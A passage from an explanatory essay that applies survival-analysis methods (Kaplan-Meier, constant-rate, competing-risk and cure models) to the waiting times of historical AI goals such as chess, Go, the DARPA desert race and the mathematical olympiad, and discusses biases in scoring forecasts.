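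DARPA had not concluded that the goal was impossible. In 2004 it held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none finished. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. A strict judge might still not count the original goal as met, because a desert race is not a military mission. But an entry that stopped in 1993 would have left out DARPA's later return to the goal.

In both programmes, the managers kept the hardware goals and dropped those that depended on discoveries. The best evidence of when they dropped a goal is the date of the last document that includes it and the date of the first in which someone omits or disowns it. For translation in the Fifth Generation project, those documents are the plan published in 1982 and Fuchi's statement of September 1987, so the managers dropped the goal at some point between the two.

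## Estimating waiting times when some goals are unmet

Once every goal has a date and a status, a historian can include the unmet ones when estimating how long AI goals take. With only ten goals, the historian can do the calculation by hand. The table lists the goals in order of the wait recorded so far.

| Goal | Posed | Status | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a desert course with nobody aboard | 2003 | met 2005 | 2 |
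| Understand connected speech, 1,000 words | 1971 | met 1976 | 5 |
| Win gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2019 | met 2025 | 6 |
| Solve Winograd schemas | 2011 | met 2019 | 8 |
| Fifth Generation project | 1982 | dropped 1992 | more than 10 |
| Household robot | 2006 | open | more than 20 |
| Robot football (RoboCup) | 1997 | open | more than 29 |
| Beat the world chess champion | 1958 | met 1997 | 39 |
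| Beat a Go champion | 1965 | met 2016 | 51 |
| Common sense | 1959 | open, disputed | more than 67 |

These goals illustrate the method. The selection favours well-documented goals and deliberately covers every kind of status, so the results below are not estimates for AI goals in general. Each wait is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be off by almost a year.

### Checking the dates

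The table uses 2003 as the start of the desert race, because a goal dates from the document in which someone posed it. DARPA announced the race in early 2003, and its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) gives a conference on 22 February 2003 as the official start. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* dates the Pentagon's approval of a public competition to 2002, and counting from that year would make the wait three years instead of two.

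The race also became easier after the announcement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Drivers Wanted in Race for $1 Million* (2003), the vehicles were to cover about 300 miles in under ten hours. The 2005 course was 132 miles. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) puts the winner's average speed at 19.1 miles an hour, and at that speed it would have covered about 190 miles in ten hours. On a strict reading, nobody met the original goal in 2005. The table counts the goal as met, following DARPA, which paid the prize.

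Simon made his chess forecast in a talk on 14 November 1957, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Deep Blue won its match in May 1997, 39 and a half years later, so either 39 or 40 years is a reasonable figure. Simon had added the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in full in Conversable Economist, 2020). A computer could not hold the official title, so beating the champion in a match is the fair test.

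Go has the weakest starting date, 1965. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good writing that year about the difficulty of programming "a reasonable game of Go". That is much easier than beating a champion, and programs did it well before 2016. Samuel's forecasts for 1984, made at about the same time as Good's article, did include a champion, so 1965 is roughly right for the harder goal. The end date could be 2017 instead of 2016, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, in 2016 and the top-ranked player a year later.

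The dates for speech understanding are the firmest. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that his team at Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated its Harpy system in September 1976. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood 5 percent of sentences, while the goal set in 1971 allowed almost 10 percent. Reddy calls the goal one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time.

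*IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019) set the olympiad goal on 7 September 2019, which was to build an AI system that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system from Google DeepMind (2024) reached the silver standard, and in July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores. The challenge had asked for proofs that a computer could check, but the two 2025 systems wrote theirs in ordinary mathematical prose, so a strict judge could dispute the July 2025 date too.

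The Fifth Generation entry treats the project's AI aims as a single unmet goal, which is a simplification because its separate targets had different outcomes. The household robot entry starts in 2006, when teams first competed at chores in RoboCup@Home, although Thring's wording dates from 1964. The calculations below test both choices. The household robot entry runs to 2026, even though the detailed evidence on home robots ends in 2025, because a robot that had taken over the housework would be world news.

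### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

The table doesn't directly show the share of goals still open after 39 years, because robot football has been open for only 29 years and we don't know whether it will still be open in ten years.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way round this in 1958. Their method looks only at the waits at which somebody met a goal. For each of them, count the goals that had been on record for that long and were still open just before. Call this number *n*, and the number met at that point *d*. The share that stayed open is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve:

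S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one bracket for every success up to year *t*. An open goal counts in *n* for as long as its record lasts and then drops out of the count without lowering the curve.

| Year | Goal met | Open just before | Share that stayed open | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | desert drive | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 5 | speech | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | olympiad | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
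| 8 | Winograd schemas | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 39 | chess | 3 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 51 | Go | 2 | 1/2 | 0.2 |

Up to year 8 the curve is the share of goals still unmet, because every goal in the table has a record at least that long. Four of the ten were met within eight years, so the curve stands at 0.6. The records of the Fifth Generation project, the household robot and robot football then end at years 10, 20 and 29. The curve stays flat, but by year 39 only chess, Go and common sense remain in the count. Chess was met that year, so the curve falls to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

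The steps double from 0.1 to 0.2 because the three remaining goals also represent those whose records ended. Each goal starts with a tenth of the total weight. When an open goal's record ends, its weight is split equally among the goals that stayed open longer, so by year 29 each of the last three has a fifth.

The median wait is 39 years, the point at which the curve falls to half or below. The median for the six met goals alone is 7 years, halfway between the waits for the olympiad and the Winograd schemas.

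The mean can't be calculated from the curve, because the curve stops at 0.2 in year 67, where the record for common sense ends, and nobody knows how much longer the last fifth will take. If every wait is capped at 67 years, the mean is the area under the curve up to that point, 33.5 years, so the true mean must be higher. The mean for met goals alone is 18.5 years.

Kaplan and Meier's method assumes that a goal whose record has ended has the same prospects as goals that have been open equally long and are still on record. This is reasonable for robot football, whose record stops at 29 years only because it is 2026, but less so for a dropped project, which its sponsors may have abandoned because it was going badly. The method also uses old goals to estimate the prospects of new ones. After year 29, the curve depends entirely on three goals posed between 1958 and 1965, and if research has changed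 since then, those goals are a poor guide to what will happen to robot football in its fourth decade.

With only ten goals, the estimate is also very uncertain. The usual formula gives the curve's value of 0.4 at year 39 a standard error of 0.19, so the share of such goals still open at that point could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 78 percent.

### The constant-rate estimate

A simpler method assumes a constant rate and finds the one with the highest likelihood. The contributions are the same as for common sense: at a rate *r*, they are *r* × e^(−*rt*) for a goal met after *t* years and e^(−*rt*) for one still open. Multiplying all ten gives

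*r*^6 × e^(−237*r*)

because there are six met goals, and the ten waits add up to 237 years. The 237 years are the exposure, the total time during which the goals were open and someone could have met them. The six met goals supply 111 of the years and the four unmet ones 126.

To find the best rate, take the logarithm, which is 6 ln *r* − 237*r*, and look for the point at which its slope is zero. The slope is 6/*r* − 237, so

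*r* = 6/237 = 0.025.

The estimate is always the number of goals met divided by the exposure. Here it is 6/237, or 2.5 percent a year, which gives a mean wait of 39.5 years. Using only the met goals gives 6/111, or 5.4 percent a year, and a mean wait of 18.5 years, because it leaves out the 126 years of exposure from the unmet goals.

Six successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the 95 percent level, the record is compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 5.5 percent a year, which means a mean wait of anywhere from 108 years down to 18. The met-only mean is right at the short end of that range of waits.

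The corrected mean of 39.5 years is close to the Kaplan-Meier median of 39 only by coincidence. At a constant rate the median is shorter than the mean, and here it would be 27 years. The two methods also give different chances of success. A new goal has a 40 percent chance of success within ten years under the Kaplan-Meier curve and 22 percent under the constant rate. Within fifty years, the chances are 60 percent and 72 percent.

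The estimates differ because the successes in the table come early or very late. In the first eight years after they were posed, the ten goals had a combined 69 years of exposure and four successes, a rate of 5.8 percent a year. After that they had 168 years of exposure and two successes, or 1.2 percent a year. Some of this difference may be luck. If the rate were constant, four or more of the six successes would fall in the first eight years about 6 percent of the time. The true chance is higher, because the eight-year cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

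A mixture of easy and hard goals, like the one in the hundred-goal example, would produce the same pattern even if each goal had its own constant rate. A forecaster who knew which group a new goal belonged to could use a separate rate for each group, but the history of these ten goals suggests that this is hard to know in advance. Simon expected chess to take ten years. When DARPA announced its race, Chuck Thorpe, who directed the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, told the Los Angeles Times that he had no confidence anyone would win soon. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote under de Moura's announcement that he had laughed when he first heard the olympiad idea, because computers were so far from it. The desert drive and the olympiad were two of the three quickest goals in the table.

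### How much depends on the list

The record contains several doubtful decisions, and a historian can test each of them by making it the other way and repeating the calculation.

| Change to the ten goals | Kaplan-Meier median (years) | Constant-rate mean (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 39.5 |
| Desert drive posed in 2002 | 39 | 39.7 |
| Household robot posed in 1964 | 39 | 46.5 |
| Common sense met in 2019 | 39 | 32.9 |
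| Fifth Generation split into four goals | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| Three quick benchmarks added | 8 | 26.9 |
| Three long-open goals added | 51 | 60.7 |

Recoding a single entry leaves the median at 39 years and moves the mean by seven years or less. For example, recording the common sense goal as met in 2019, after 60 years, adds a seventh success and takes seven years off the exposure, so the mean is 230/7, or about 32.9 years. If the goal was instead met at an unknown time between 2019 and 2026, the mean is 33.4 years.

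The recoding has a larger effect on the end of the curve. Common sense has the longest wait, so counting it as met drops the curve from 0.2 to zero at year 60. Taken literally, that would mean every AI goal is met within 60 years. The only evidence for this would be one disputed entry, so the last step of a Kaplan-Meier curve is unreliable when only one goal is left in the count.

Splitting the Fifth Generation project into separate goals replaces one dropped entry with the four goals that other people later met, after about 12, 28, 38 and 41 years. Where the date of success is a range, the calculation uses the midpoint. These four goals change the median by only half a year, partly by luck, because two of them fall near the existing median.

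Adding entries matters more. If the list also included three benchmarks that systems passed after 1, 1 and 3 years, it would have 13 goals, seven of them met by year 8. The curve would then fall to 6/13, or 0.46, at year 8, and the median would be 8 years instead of 39.

Adding one quickly met benchmark leaves the survival curve at 0.55 after year 8 and the median at 39 years. Adding two puts the curve at exactly 0.5 from year 8 to year 39, so the median could be anywhere between 8 and 39 years. The range is so wide because nobody met any of the ten goals between those years. The mean falls less sharply. Adding three such benchmarks lowers it from 39.5 to 26.9 years, because they add three to the number of goals met but only five years to the total exposure.

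Including unmet goals has the opposite effect. The published lists from before 2000 contain three AI capabilities that still look unmet: largely taking over the composition of popular music, which Samuel forecast, Reddy's self-replicating system, and Gray's program that replaces a programming staff. These have been unmet for about 62, 38 and 27 years, respectively. Adding them leaves the curve at 0.52 after chess, just above half, so the median moves to 51 years.

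Changing the formula on the original ten goals moves the median from 39 years to 27, while changing three entries can move it to 8 or 51. The choice of list therefore matters more than the choice between two sound formulas, and a historian who chose the entries after seeing these results could get almost any median between 8 and 51. A published estimate should state the rule used to select the goals. Reporting the whole curve is also safer, because the three quick benchmarks lower the curve by only about 0.14 at year 8 but lower the median by 31 years.

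### The same method on mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts has also used the Kaplan-Meier method to study how long mathematical conjectures take to be resolved, using a much longer record. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the group collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In 2020 the group updated the list, marked the conjectures whose status had changed and calculated a survival curve.

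An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, the time after which half the conjectures remain open, fitted the result closely. The study's summary rounds this to "about 100 years". At a constant rate, a half-life of 117 years means an open conjecture has a 0.59 percent chance of being resolved each year, and the mean wait is 169 years. The ten AI goals, each with a 2.5 percent chance of being met each year, have a half-life of 27 years, so on these figures the conjectures took about four times as long.

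The fit is rougher than the figure of 117 makes it look. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, and the group used a spreadsheet function to fit that line. The last point on the survival curve, at 750 years, was zero, which has no logarithm, so the group left it out. Bergal thinks the fit is reasonably good anyway. That seems right, because the fitted curve has about 1 percent of conjectures still open after 750 years.

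The curve reaches zero because somebody eventually resolved the conjecture with the longest wait, as in the common-sense example. A bigger worry is that a line fitted this way normally weights every point equally, although the later points rest on far fewer conjectures. Dividing the number of resolved conjectures by the combined years that all the conjectures were open would avoid this and needs only the same list.

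Bergal also acknowledges several biases. People may remember old conjectures more readily if someone has solved them, and forgetting the unsolved ones would make the waits look too short. Very recently solved conjectures may also be easier to remember, which could bias the estimate if mathematicians now pose conjectures at a different rate than they used to. Other conjectures may be notable because they went unsolved for so long, so the list may include too many hard ones and make the waits look too long.

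Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, so the half-life applies only to conjectures that people remember as notable. Applying it to all conjectures or to all hard intellectual problems would need a separate argument.

Bergal claims only that the result may help in forming a prior for AI to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. Many AI goals are unlike mathematical problems. Building a car that drives across a desert, for example, depends partly on money and engineering, and DARPA could speed it up by offering a prize. The mathematical record also counts a conjecture as resolved whether it is proved or refuted, whereas a goal such as "build a robot that does the housework" can be resolved only by achieving it.

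The study dates from before AI systems began to settle conjectures themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

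If the half-life is 117 years, about 40 percent of conjectures should be settled within 87 years, so one resolution after 87 years is not surprising. It would be surprising if many conjectures of all ages were resolved in the same few years, because at 0.59 percent a year, about three of every hundred open conjectures should be resolved in five years. Anyone can check this by counting how many of the conjectures still open when AI Impacts updated its list in 2020 have been resolved since.

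## Allowing for goals that may never be met

The Kaplan-Meier curve for the ten goals puts the share met within 51 years at 80 percent, although people have met only six of the ten. The other 20 points come from an assumption about the unmet goals. By year 8 people had met four goals, or 40 percent. Only chess, Go and common sense stayed open and on record as far as year 39, and by year 51 people had met two of those three. The method applies this two-thirds to all six goals that were still open after year 8:

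0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

The Fifth Generation project, the household robot and robot football therefore each count as two-thirds of a success.

In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) write that censoring relies on the assumption that cases no longer observed have the same future risk as cases that remain. They add that censoring implies the event would eventually happen in every case if observation lasted long enough. Neither has to be true of AI goals. People drop some goals because they look hopeless, and there may be others that nobody will ever meet.

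### Why a goal left the record

According to *Harvesting information from Kaplan-Meier plots*, censoring does no harm when a patient is censored only because they haven't been in the study for long enough. The same is true of the robot football goal. If a goal was abandoned, whether censoring it does harm depends on why it was abandoned.

In a new hypothetical set of 100 goals, researchers meet 40 in the first ten years. In year 10, sponsors drop 20 of the remaining 60. Researchers keep working on the other 40 and meet 20 of them by year 20. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still open is 0.6 × (1 − 20/40) = 0.3, so 70 percent appear to have been met.

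If the 20 dropped goals had budgets that ended on a fixed date regardless of progress, they are a fair sample of the 60, and researchers would have met about ten of them if the work had continued. The estimate of 70 percent is then right, as long as it means the share that people would meet if nobody stopped trying. If sponsors instead correctly judged the 20 goals hopeless and dropped them for that reason, researchers would never have met any of them, the true share is 60 percent, and the estimate is ten percentage points too high.

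The record is the same in both cases, with 40 goals met, 20 dropped, 20 more met and 20 open, so no calculation on it can show which case is true. Tsiatis (1975) proved more generally, in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, that unless the different outcomes are assumed to be independent, such data do not determine what would have happened if one outcome had been impossible. The historian therefore has to look at why the sponsors stopped.

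Goals are often abandoned for a mix of reasons. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a fixed ten-year term, which suggests that its funding ran out on schedule. But its managers dropped translation halfway through, while spending was still rising, which suggests that they judged it too hard. Other groups later met all four of the project's AI targets that had a usable test. So the managers were probably right that they could not meet the targets in ten years, but their decision was poor evidence that nobody could. If this is typical, dropped goals are met at a lower rate than goals people keep working on, but the rate is not zero.

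A partial remedy is to give more weight to goals that stayed on record but resemble the dropped ones. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes this for patients who change hospital because a treatment isn't working. The analyst uses recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each patient was to remain in the study, and gives more weight to those who remained despite being unlikely to. For AI goals, the characteristics might be the sponsor, the field and whether success needed a scientific discovery. The method needs dozens of dropped goals, and only one of the ten goals was dropped.

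It is often better to keep tracking a goal after it is dropped. A historian can usually find out whether someone else met it, whereas a doctor may never hear from a patient again. If the Fifth Generation project's broadest aim, intelligence approaching a person's, counts as still open in 2026, its record covers 44 years instead of ten, and the estimated share of goals met within 51 years is 77.5 percent.

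When a dropped goal is resumed, the wait can be measured in two ways. DARPA's work on self-driving vehicles ran from 1983 to 1993 and resumed with the desert race, from 2003 to 2005. If a historian accepts the race as meeting the earlier goal, the wait is 22 calendar years, of which DARPA had a programme for about 12. A forecast of when something will happen should use the 22 years, because sponsors may also abandon future goals for a while. The 12 years are a better guide to how long the work takes, and an estimate of that should leave the idle years out of the exposure.

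### Dropping as a competing outcome

Medical statisticians call an event that prevents the one they are studying a competing risk. For example, a patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease. Austin and colleagues studied patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure. When they censored patients who died of other causes, they estimated a 43.0 percent chance of cardiovascular death within five years, which describes a world where nobody dies of anything else. When they treated the other deaths as a competing outcome, the estimate fell to 36.8 percent.

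The method for competing outcomes is the Aalen-Johansen estimate, which Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978. At each success it takes the share of goals that people have neither met nor dropped, *U*, and multiplies it by the fraction of those goals met at that point. The share met by year *t* is the sum

*M*(*t*) = *U*₁ × *d*₁/*n*₁ + *U*₂ × *d*₂/*n*₂ + …

with one term for each success up to year *t*. As before, *n* is the number of goals still in the count and *d* the number met. The difference from Kaplan-Meier is that dropping a goal lowers *U*, so the dropped goal's weight does not pass to the others.

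| Year | Event | In the count | *U* just before | Met so far | Dropped so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | four goals met | 10 falling to 7 | 1.0 falling to 0.7 | 40% | 0% |
| 10 | Fifth Generation project dropped | 6 | 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 39 | chess met | 3 | 0.5 | 57% | 10% |
| 51 | Go met | 2 | 0.33 | 73% | 10% |

The share met within 51 years is 73 percent instead of 80. The 7-point difference is the two-thirds of a success that the Kaplan-Meier estimate included for the dropped project. The remaining 27 percent consists of 10 percent dropped and 17 percent still open. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against reading the whole remainder as the share still open.

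Two separate Kaplan-Meier estimates don't add up in this way. Treating the dropped goal as censored gives 80 percent met, and treating the met goals as censored gives 17 percent dropped, which would leave only 3 percent open.

The choice between 80 and 73 percent depends partly on the question being asked. The Aalen-Johansen figure is the share of goals that people meet before dropping them, so it excludes later successes by other groups. That may suit someone deciding whether to fund a project, but a forecast of when a capability will exist should count success by any group.

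*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends the competing-outcome analysis when competing events make up more than 10 percent of cases, or are at least as common as the event of interest. The illustration, with one dropped goal in ten, just misses this threshold. A fuller record would probably exceed it, since historians can easily miss dropped goals, and 40 percent of the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story gave up.

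### A share of goals that nobody ever meets

Some goals might stay open however long people worked on them. Cancer researchers developed a model for the equivalent case, patients who will never relapse because treatment has cured them. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, trace it to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. It divides the cases into two groups:

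S(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × S₀(*t*)

Here *p* is the never-met share and S₀ is the survival curve of the goals that people can meet. As the years pass, S₀ falls to zero and the whole curve levels off at *p*. (Some papers use *p* for the other group, so it is worth checking before borrowing a number.)

Under this model, the longer a goal stays open, the more likely it is never to be met. If 20 percent of goals will never be met and people meet each of the others at a rate of 4 percent a year, the share still open after 30 years is 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−1.2) = 0.44. The chance that an open goal will never be met is then 0.2/0.44, or 45 percent. After 60 years it is 73 percent.

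A goal that is never met need not be impossible. In studies where the event is death, nobody is immune, and Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interpret the cured share in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* as the people whose risk becomes negligible after a long enough time. Similarly, an AI goal may never be met because people have stopped wanting it, or because it is so hard that its rate of being met is close to zero. In a forecast that ends in 2100, a goal that would take ten thousand years is equivalent to an impossible one.

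In the extreme case, nobody ever achieves any of the four unmet goals. Then 40 percent of the ten goals are never met, and the 60 percent met within 51 years are the six that people have already met.

| Treatment of the unmet goals | Met within 51 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped goal censored (Kaplan-Meier) | 80% | 39 years |
| Dropping as a competing outcome (Aalen-Johansen) | 73% | 39 years |
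| No unmet goal ever achieved | 60% | 39 years |

The median does not change because it depends on when the share of goals met reaches half. In all three rows, the share is 40 percent from year 8 until the chess success in year 39 raises it to 60, 57 or exactly 50 percent. Because the bottom row only just reaches half, adding one more goal that nobody ever meets would move its median to 51 years, and adding three would leave it with no median.

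A standard check is to try extreme assumptions about the missing cases, which *Survival Analysis Part IV* calls a "best case – worst case" scenario. Here the worst case is 60 percent, but the best case is higher than 80 percent. Nine of the ten goals will have been met within 51 years if other people achieve the Fifth Generation project's aims by 2033, robots beat the world football champions by 2048 and a household robot succeeds by 2057. The range from 60 to 80 percent covers the reasonable treatments of this record, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only ten goals.

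### Why ten goals cannot separate "never" from "slowly"

One can fit the never-met model to the ten goals by assuming a constant rate for the goals that people can meet. Each met goal contributes (1 − *p*) × *r* × e^(−*rt*) to the likelihood, and each unmet goal contributes *p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(−*rt*). The table gives the best-fitting rate for each of four values of the never-met share. The third column compares the probability of the ten waits with their probability if the never-met share were zero.

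| Never-met share | Mean wait for the other goals | Relative likelihood | Met within 30 years | Still open after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5 years | 1 | 53% | under 1% |
| 20% | 28 years | 0.94 | 53% | 20% |
| 40% | 23 years | 0.49 | 44% | 40% |
| 60% | 21 years | 0.10 | 31% | 60% |

The record is almost equally probable whether all goals are eventually met or a fifth never are. The best-fitting share of never-met goals is about 8 percent, but at the 95 percent level the record is compatible with any share from zero to a little over half. The first two rows give the same chance of success within 30 years, so the choice between them hardly matters for a forecast of that length, though it matters a great deal over 200 years.

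A very slow rate is even harder to rule out. If each of the four unmet goals had a 0.2 percent chance of being met every year, a mean wait of 500 years, the chance that all four would still be open today is 78 percent. If the goals were impossible, it would be 100 percent. These chances are far too close to distinguish a very slow rate from impossibility.

The shape of the curve is no better as a guide to the share of goals that will never be met. Its flat stretch at 20 percent, from year 51 to year 67, rests only on the disputed entry for common sense. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), judging by eye that a curve has leveled off can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share even in medical data.

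The ten goals include a much longer flat stretch, from year 8 to year 39, when the curve stays at 60 percent. If every record had stopped at 38 years, a historian could have concluded from three decades without a success that people would never meet the other six goals, but people later met two of them, the goals for chess and Go.

Dropped goals make it even harder to estimate the share of goals that will never be met. If sponsors drop the hopeless goals early, most of those left in the count are ones that people can meet, and the curve showing the share still unmet may fall towards zero even though the never-met share is large. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models* (2024) makes the general point that selective dropping and a never-met share are difficult to estimate from the same data, because each makes the other harder to detect.

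### What would separate them

To estimate the share of goals that will never be met, a historian needs to have followed the goals for longer than the slowest achievable goal takes to meet. Statisticians call this sufficient follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that without it, a case still open late in the record could be one that will eventually close or one that never will. When follow-up is too short, the estimated share is often too high, according to Silva-Resende and colleagues.

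Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021), in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data*, analyse a test that compares the flat stretch at the end of the curve with the period just before it:

1. Measure the time from the last success to the end of the longest record.
2. Go back the same length of time before the last success.
3. Count the successes in that earlier period, leaving out the last one.

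If there were many successes in the earlier period and none in the later one, the achievable cases have probably all succeeded already. In a large sample, rejecting at the 5 percent level the hypothesis that follow-up was too short requires at least ten successes in the earlier period.

For the ten goals, the last success is in year 51 and the longest record ends in year 67, so the flat stretch is 16 years. The 16 years before the last success include only chess, so the count is one. With six met goals, the count could not have exceeded five. The test would also have avoided the mistake at year 38, when the count was three.

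Much larger samples can also fail the test. Maller and colleagues applied it to 4,248 patients with one type of brain cancer, whose curve suggested that 32 percent were cured. The last death came 435 months after the start, and the longest record ended at 503 months, a gap of 68 months. Only three other patients died in the 68 months before the last death, so the follow-up was insufficient. For 54,375 patients with other types, the corresponding count was 13, and the test supported a cured share of about 20 percent.

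A smaller sample can pass if the events come early and the records are long. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined a leukaemia trial with 261 patients, of whom 174 relapsed, died or did not respond to the first treatment. The last of these events came after 4.6 years, and the curve then stayed flat at about 33 percent until 7.3 years. The equally long period before the flat stretch contained 19 events, well above the threshold. When they cut the data off after one year, the curve was still falling.

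Tracking many goals can partly make up for a short record. Suppose that a hundred goals stay open for another 50 years without a single success. If each had a 0.2 percent chance of being met every year, there would be about ten successes on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. With only four goals, the chance of none would be 67 percent. So a hundred goals could rule out a mean wait of 500 years, but not a mean wait of 50,000 years.

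The strict definition of sufficient follow-up is too demanding for AI goals, because the wait has no upper limit if goals are met at a constant rate. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) uses a looser definition, "practically" sufficient follow-up, which requires only that a success after the end of the record is very unlikely. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a similar check, which divides the estimated share of achievable cases still open at the end, S₀, by the share of all cases still open, S, and requires a result under 0.05. For the ten goals with a never-met share of 20 percent, the result is 0.09/0.27, or about 0.33.

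The published AI lists from 1958 to 2016 include 26 entries for goals that have been met, some of them repeats, so a pooled record might contain enough successes to pass such a test. But half of the 26 come from the 2016 survey, whose goals have been on record for only ten years.

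## Checking whether goals are now being met faster

A goal posed in 2015 and met by 2026 took at most 11 years, but one posed in 1960 could have taken 66. Anyone who compares only met goals, grouped by the decade they were posed, will therefore find shorter waits in later decades, even if AI research has not sped up.

The hundred-goal example shows how strong this illusion can be. Suppose researchers posed a hundred goals in each of 1966, 1996 and 2016, and that open goals were always met at a rate of 2 percent a year.

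| Posed | Met by 2026, of 100 | Met-only average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 70 | 24.1 |
| 1996 | 45 | 13.5 |
| 2016 | 18 | 4.8 |

The average wait falls to a fifth of what it was, although the goals are equally hard and the rate never changes.

### Splitting the ten goals at 1990

Five of the ten illustrative goals date from before 1990 and five from after, and three in each group have been met. The older three took 5 years (speech), 39 years (chess) and 51 years (Go). The newer three took 2 years (the desert drive), 6 years (the olympiad) and 8 years (the Winograd schemas).

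| | Posed before 1990 | Posed after 1990 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait of the met goals (years) | 31.7 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Exposure, all five goals (years) | 172 | 65 | |
| Exposure per met goal (years) | 57 | 22 | 2.6 |

Judging by the met goals alone, AI goals now take about a sixth as long as they used to. Much of this speedup is an illusion caused by the newer goals having had less time. Even if all ten goals had the same rate of 2.5 percent a year, we would expect the met goals to average about 22 years in the older group and 10 in the newer one, a ratio of 2.3.

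Dividing exposure by the number of met goals corrects for this, and the ratio falls to 2.6. But six met goals are weak evidence that newer goals are being met faster. If the rate were the same for both groups, three or more of the six successes would fall among the newer goals about 21 percent of the time. At the 95 percent level, the rate for newer goals could be anything from a third of the older rate to about twenty times it. Leaving out just the olympiad goal would reduce the ratio to 1.9.

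The remaining ratio of 2.6 may also overstate the speed-up. In the ten-goal record, people met goals much faster in the first eight years than later. About half of the newer goals' exposure falls in those early years, compared with about a fifth of the older goals'. If this pattern had been the same before and after 1990, it would produce a ratio of about 1.6 without any speed-up.

### A perfect forecaster who looks biased

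People who check old forecasts can make the same mistake. Suppose someone gives an event a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. Reviewers can score the forecast as soon as the event happens, but if it doesn't happen, they have to wait until 2030. A review in 2026 will therefore include the early successes and none of the failures, so the forecaster will seem too cautious.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested this by simulating 100,000 random events. Each event had its own probability of happening at any given time and its own scheduled date. The simulated forecaster always gave the exact probability that the event would happen by that date. Lehmann scored the forecasts at ten points. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecasts matched the results only at the last point, when every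 scheduled date had passed.

Lehmann found the same effect in real data from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. In August 2024 it had 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no questions with a known answer. In 35 of these questions, the event happened before the scheduled date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency with which forecast events happened by 1.47 percentage points.

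Lehmann points out that including them could only have raised it, because an event that resolves early must have happened. The size of the shift is surprising, though, since the 35 events were only 1.7 percent of the sample.

The remedy is to score only forecasts whose scheduled date has passed, even though this discards some real results and can mean a long wait. In 2008, for example, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which nobody can score fully until 2038. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that anyone could check the years already past.

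The same caution applies to surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, respondents put success at the Putnam mathematics competition 34 years away, and AI systems have already beaten its best human entrants. This is weaker evidence that experts underestimate AI than it seems, because a milestone forecast for 2050 can already have arrived early but can't yet be late.

### Counting only goals whose time is up

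Most AI goals have no deadline, but a historian can give them all the same time limit, such as ten years from when they were posed, and leave out any goal posed less than ten years ago.

People met one of the five older goals within ten years (speech understanding) and two of the four newer goals posed by 2016 (the desert drive and the Winograd schemas). The olympiad goal has also been met, but the historian has to leave it out because it dates from 2019. If nobody had met it, the historian could not count it as a failure until 2029, and counting it only if it succeeds would bias the result.

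The share of goals met within ten years rose from 20 percent in the older group to 50 percent in the newer group. This is also weak evidence, because only three of the nine goals were met in that time, and chance alone would put at least two of those three in the newer group 40 percent of the time.

The published lists provide more cases. The four from 1958 to 1999 name 25 AI capabilities, and by the rough grading used earlier, only one of these, Reddy's chess machine, was clearly met within ten years. Of the 32 milestones on the 2016 list, 13 were clearly met within ten years and another 12 are unclear. This difference is much too large to be luck, but the lists differ in difficulty. Gray, for example, expected his imitation game to take up to fifty years, while the 2016 respondents gave 20 of their 32 milestones at least even odds of being met within ten.

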